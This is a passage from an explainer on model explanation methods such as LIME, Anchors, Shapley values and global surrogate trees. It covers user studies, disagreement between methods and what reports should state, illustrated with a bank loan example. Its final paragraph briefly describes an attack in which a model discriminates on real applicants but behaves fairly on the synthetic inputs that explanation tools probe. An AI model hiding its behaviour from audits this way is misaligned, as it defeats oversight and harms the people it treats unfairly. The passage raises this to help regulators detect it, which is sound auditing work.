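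Weights helped most with the wine model, whose features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the less linear mushroom model. This agrees with the loan example, where no set of weights can express the two-branch rule exactly. Participants also found the tree harder to remember than to read, and they predicted less accurately from memory. A risk manager who can look at the tree while working would not have this problem. With either kind of metamodel, the counterfactual task was harder than prediction because participants had to reason backwards from the output.

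The size of a metamodel also affects what people learn from it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on house prices in which people could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight. Results from tests with six features may therefore be too optimistic for a bank whose model uses fifty.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues studied only global explanations because, they argue, people tend to apply the same rule to every case instead of forming a new one for each. If so, readers of a local explanation are likely to use it where it doesn't hold, for example by assuming that income carries the same weight for applicant B as it did for applicant A.

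### Local explanations against a global metamodel

Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation directly. Their source model was BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than current ones, fine-tuned to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. It was right 89.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. The researchers chose this task because people have few preconceptions about it. But in the newsgroup experiments, workers could use what they already knew about religion.

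Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed BERT's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower BERT's confidence in that prediction. They had to keep the review's meaning and could see BERT's confidence change as they typed. Explanations appeared only during training, so the test measured what people had learned from them. A control group did the same tasks without explanations.

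Some participants saw local explanations, which highlighted the words that mattered in each review. These came from LIME or from integrated gradients, which scores words using the network's internal calculations. Others saw a global explanation, a linear metamodel trained to imitate BERT. A word had the same weight in every review, and these participants also saw cue words, the words with the largest weights.

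No explanation clearly improved people's ability to guess BERT's verdict. Half of the reviews were fake, and the control group guessed correctly 57.1% of the time. But the global metamodel significantly improved people's edits in the test, while edits by people who had seen local explanations reduced BERT's confidence no more than edits by people who had seen no explanation.

A likely reason is that people can apply the same list of influential words to every review. A local explanation may give a word a different weight each time, so people have to work out which weights are typical. The cue words may also have been easier to remember than highlights spread over 20 reviews, so some of the benefit may have come from the format rather than the scope of the explanation.

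The metamodel helped people lower BERT's confidence but did not clearly help them predict its verdict. To lower its confidence, a person needs to know only a few words that push it one way, whereas predicting its verdict means weighing up all the words in a review. In the same study, some people saw the actual weights of a simple linear classifier, which are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. They could flip its verdict on 36.7% of training reviews, compared with 8.2% for a control group. In the test, when the weights were no longer visible, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. They guessed its verdicts correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the control group.

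### Perceived usefulness

Researchers often ask people to rate explanations, which is easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal did both. Students rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, the combined explanation averaged 5.10, second to LIME's 5.36, but it improved students' accuracy in predicting the system's output by only 0.3 percentage points.

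Ratings of single explanations were no better a guide to accuracy. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, and the range for film reviews was almost the same. This doesn't prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated, as Hase and Bansal point out, but it does mean that ratings can't replace a test.

In the Anchors study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 thought they were more precise with anchors. This agrees with the precision figures, and the two students who thought they were more precise with LIME were wrong. However, the students seem to have predicted more cases correctly with LIME.

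A wrong explanation can leave a reader confident but mistaken. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people can form a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. Its main measure, fixed in advance, was forward simulation on 20 cases. It separately examined whether people who felt they understood the model could predict it.

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare verbal descriptions of feature scores with the reasons that language models write for their own answers. In 2025, Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE's rules with 18 people from their own organisation, IBM. One group saw GloVE's rules and the other saw GELPE's, and everyone predicted whether a language model judge would label each of ten prompts harmful. Both sets of rules are global explanations, and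 the study had no group without an explanation.

People given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and people given GELPE's 58%. If the groups were equal in size, each made 90 predictions, so the gap is about two answers. Gajcin and colleagues describe this as a marginal improvement in understanding, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The rules matched at most 74% of either judge's verdicts on this dataset, XSTest, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have been wrong about at least a quarter of the prompts. The verdicts may also have been unusually hard to predict, because XSTest tests whether models wrongly treat safe requests as harmful.

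Participants rated GloVE higher on average than GELPE on every measure of satisfaction, and the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). With several measures and so few participants, one result at this level is weak evidence even about perceived usefulness. Gajcin and colleagues also acknowledge that participants struggled to understand GloVE's explanations.

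## Choosing a method, and what to do when two explanations disagree

No method did best on every task in the user studies, so the choice should start from the question somebody wants to answer. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers handing over a ranked list of influential variables when decision-makers want to know how a feasible change would alter the prediction.

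The table matches six questions to methods. A "run" is one input on which somebody runs the source model.

| Question | Suitable method | Access needed | Runs of the model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model approve this applicant? | Anchors, or LIME for a borderline case | Ability to run the model on chosen inputs | Anchors: about 60 to accept one perfect rule, more for the whole search. LIME: 5,000 by default | How many other people the reason applies to |
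| What would change the decision? | Altered copies of the applicant, starting with single changes | Ability to run the model on chosen inputs | One per copy. With 20 yes/no features, 20 single changes and 190 pairs | Whether the applicant can make the change, and whether it affects repayment |
| Which features drive decisions overall? | A tree, rule set or other global metamodel | Outputs for a whole dataset | One per case, plus any invented cases | Small groups, and the reasons for single decisions |
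| Which groups does the model treat differently? | Approval rates by group, from the model's own outputs | Outputs and group membership | One per case | Why the rates differ, and groups nobody recorded |
| Where does the model fail? | An error tree or assessor | Outputs and true answers | One per case with a known answer | Why it fails, and cases with no known answer, such as refused applicants |
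| What does the network represent? | Rules over activations, a probe or an activation reader | The network's activations | One per input, plus those needed to train a reader | Whether the network uses the information to decide |

Local explanations require many model runs when a bank wants to explain many decisions. Running LIME with its default settings for all 1,000 loan applicants would take five million runs, while fitting a tree to the same applicants takes 1,000. Exact Shapley values, which measure each feature's contribution to an output, need 2^d runs for d features, according to the comparison in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, or 128 runs for seven features and over a million for 20.

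Anchors don't show what would change a decision. A rule for loan approval can give applicants conditions they could work to meet, as the Alan Turing Institute suggests in its description of the method, but a rule for refusal is less helpful. Suppose a non-customer with a low income and high debt is given the anchor "low income and not a customer: reject". Opening an account would get this person the loan, but a higher income would not, because the model also rejects high-income applicants with high debt. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that alters the output. Here, it would name only the account.

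When comparing groups, starting from the model's own outputs is safer, because a metamodel can exaggerate the differences between groups, as the two-leaf loan tree does for income. A model can also approve two groups at the same rate for different reasons, so a researcher may also want to compare explanations between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test of equal treatment based on this comparison and reports more stable results with Shapley values than with LIME.

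The last question in the table is about a network's internals, and an explanation of one output doesn't answer it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explainability, which concerns the outputs a language model gives for particular tasks, from mechanistic interpretability, which concerns its inner workings.

### How often explanation methods disagree

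Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use local explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the output. Nearly all thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things.

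The researchers turned these comparisons into six measures. Two of them are:

- feature agreement = the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common
- rank correlation = 1 if two explanations put the features in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite

Two LIME explanations of the same model's decision on applicant A, differing only in neighbourhood width, illustrate such scores. In the narrow neighbourhood, where each altered feature divides a sample's weight by ten, LIME ranks debt first, income second and customer status third. In the wide one, where each altered feature multiplies the weight by 0.8, income and customer status swap places. Feature agreement for the top two features is therefore 1/2, and the rank correlation over all three is 0.5.

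Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. All six methods give local scores, so we can't tell from these figures how often a global metamodel would conflict with a local explanation.

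The data scientists had no established way to settle disagreements. In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five described no way of resolving the disagreements, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. This leaves room for abuse. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that somebody could pick whichever explanation best rationalises an unfair decision. A bank can guard against suspicion of this by choosing its method before it sees any results.

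Agreement between methods is only moderately reassuring. *XALIGN* (2026) compared three methods on German credit data and found similar patterns for features such as loan size and duration, but for other features the methods sometimes disagreed even on the direction of the effect. It treats agreement as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a sign of where to look more closely. But LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on unrealistic inputs, so they can make the same mistake.

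### Finding the cause

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends four steps when two sets of feature scores conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, using the same features.
2. Compare how they treat an absent feature, and what reference case they use.
3. Measure the sampling error of each against a run with more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

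An analyst should also check that both explanations are of the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that one explanation method can give different feature scores to models that make the same predictions. If a bank retrains its model between two explanations, the reasons for its decisions may have changed even if the decisions haven't.

The third step is worth doing early because it takes little effort. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when numerical features are divided into ranges. Explanations often changed substantially while the predictions did not. But with five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they varied between repeated runs on the same case, so comparing one run before the division with one run after it could not have separated the effect from noise. The top-ranked features stayed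 the same throughout, so the noise matters most to readers who look at lower-ranked features.

Two methods can also differ after the sampling error has gone. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace such differences to interactions between features and to correlations between them. Their example is

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect of X₁ is 3X₁ in half of the cases and −3X₁ in the other half. A method that measures X₁ alone averages these to zero, while a method that counts interactions in full gives X₁ a large effect. X₄ also tends to be high when X₃ is high, so a method that preserves this correlation credits X₄ with some of the effect of X₃.

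Herbinger and colleagues resolve such disagreements by splitting the inputs into regions where the methods agree. In their example, both methods give X₁ the same effect within the cases where X₂ = 1, and again within those where X₂ = −1. For the loan data, splitting on income is enough. Within each income group, debt and customer status are uncorrelated and only one of them affects the decision, so neither cause of disagreement remains.

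### Two explanations of applicant B

Applicant B has a low income, high debt and an account with the bank. The two-leaf tree, "approve if high income", predicts that the model will refuse B, but the model approves B. B's anchor is "low income and existing customer", a rule that covers 5% of applicants. An analyst can check the possible causes of the disagreement in order.

The metamodel is unfaithful for B. The tree outputs "reject" where the model outputs "approve", so the tree can't explain this decision. Running the model once on B is enough to find this out, but it doesn't show whether the tree also disagrees with the model on other cases.

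**Did the explanations use different query distributions?** They often do. *ReasonX*, for instance, fits its global surrogate to the dataset and its local surrogate to a generated neighbourhood of one case. But here both explanations used the 1,000 applicants. Other inputs wouldn't have changed the anchor's precision, because the model approves every low-income customer. They would have changed only its coverage, to 15% if a program drew each feature separately and to 25% if all eight combinations were equally common.

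The tree depends more on the inputs. If every combination of inputs were equally common, the tree could be "approve if existing customer", which is right about B but has lower fidelity on the actual applicants. Getting B right is therefore a poor reason to prefer one metamodel to another.

The two explanations answer different questions. The tree describes how the model treats most low-income applicants, and the anchor describes what is enough to get B approved. Both are true if the tree is read as a rule with exceptions. Herbinger and colleagues don't count such a pair as a disagreement, because they compare only explanations with the same scope.

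The analyst can now test both explanations on the model itself.

| Input | Runs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| B with a high income | 1 | Reject |
| B with low debt | 1 | Approve |
| B without an account | 1 | Reject |
| The other 49 low-income customers | 49 | Approve all 49 |

The altered copies support the anchor by showing that B's approval depends on both the account and the low income, while debt makes no difference. The model would reject B if B's income were higher, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from the tree. The dataset contains real applicants like each of these copies, so the results don't depend on unrealistic inputs.

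The other 49 approvals show that B belongs to a group the tree gets wrong. If the model had rejected many of them, the anchor would have been unreliable and the analyst would have had to look for another reason. Even though the model approved all 50, it could still reject similar applicants in future. If these 50 were a random sample of such people, the true refusal rate could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

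The bank can then split the low-income applicants by customer status, which adds a third leaf and raises the tree's fidelity from 90% to 95%, or it can keep the two-leaf tree and state the exception beside it. The larger tree is better here because it is still easy to read. For a model with dozens of features and hundreds of small exceptions, adding a leaf for each exception would make the tree useless as a summary, so the bank would have to choose which exceptions to mention.

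Group size shouldn't be the only consideration, because these 50 low-income customers account for half of the model's mistakes. An analyst who dismissed B as part of the tree's 10% error would overlook the group the model handles worst.

### One person's reason and the general pattern

A local explanation by itself doesn't show how common its reason is. LIME would give applicants A and B three weights each, but the weights wouldn't show that A's reason applies to 450 applicants and B's to 50. LIME makes altered copies of a single applicant, and the number of copies doesn't depend on how many similar people there are.

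The coverage of an anchor comes closer, but it requires a dataset as well as the case, and it can still mislead. The rule "approve customers with low debt" covers 250 applicants, including 225 with a high income. The rule is true of those 225, but they would get the loan even if they weren't customers.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) includes in each explanation the number of people it covers. For one applicant, the explanation is that the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving credit burden above 73. The paper notes that these rules summarise the model's outputs and don't explain its computations. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later version of this research, likewise accepts a rule only if no previous case breaks it. This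 makes the rule easy to check, but a single exception excludes an otherwise useful rule.

A global explanation has the reverse problem, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives a way to measure it. The local relevance of a set of features for one applicant is the probability that the model gives the same output for a random applicant with the same values for those features. Global relevance is the average of this probability over all applicants.

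| Feature | Global relevance | Local relevance for A | Local relevance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Customer status | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Income is the best single feature for the dataset but almost useless for B. The local figures are also the precisions of the one-condition anchors. Each global figure equals one minus the average Gini impurity after splitting on that feature, so the feature with the highest global figure is also the first split in a greedy tree.

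Koriche and Bounia's algorithm finds a set of features with nearly the highest possible global relevance, and only needs to run the model. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but rises very steeply as the required accuracy increases. Halving the search's threshold for ignoring small effects multiplies the bound on runs by more than 60. The guarantee also assumes that features vary independently, which they don't in the loan data.

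Average effects can mislead in the same way. If every applicant had a low income, the model would approve 300 of them, and if every applicant had a high income, it would approve 700. On a chart of these averages, known as a partial dependence plot, a higher income would appear to help, although it would make the model reject B. Carrillo and colleagues describe an alternative plot with a separate line for each case, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

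Starting with the whole dataset and then examining single cases makes sense for a risk manager, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) suggests the same order for engineering models. A refused applicant needs an explanation of their own refusal first, and a count of similar refusals can then show whether the reason is common.

### What a report should state

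*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature scores. Researchers who follow it report which model and output they explain, how they define the features, how they alter inputs, and how many samples and which random seeds they use. They also report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

A researcher can also sanity-check an explanation by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, or retraining the model on shuffled labels, and seeing whether the explanation changes. If it stays much the same, it can't be describing what the model learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a wrong explanation can change too.

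None of the ten items is specifically about coverage or about fidelity by group. Applicant B's case shows why a bank needs both. A short report on each of the two explanations could read as follows.

| | Two-leaf tree | B's anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Approve if high income, otherwise reject | Approve if low income and existing customer |
| Inputs used | The 1,000 applicants | The 1,000 applicants |
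| Fidelity | 90%, against 50% for a constant guess | 100% of the applicants it covers |
| Coverage | All applicants | 50 applicants (5%) |
| Where it fails | Wrong for all 50 low-income customers and all 50 high-income applicants with high debt | Makes no prediction for the other 950 |

A LIME explanation has no definite coverage, so anyone reporting one should give the width of the neighbourhood, the fit on the altered copies and how much the feature weights vary over repeated runs. For applicant A, with the halving weights, readers would see from the R² of 0.60 that the linear formula misses much of the model's behaviour even among the copies used to fit it.

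Knowing which inputs an explanation used matters most when the bank or its supplier has something to hide. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the unrealistic copies that LIME and KernelSHAP create. A regulator who knows the inputs can repeat the test on real applicants. The report should also name every method the bank tried, including those whose results it chose not to use.
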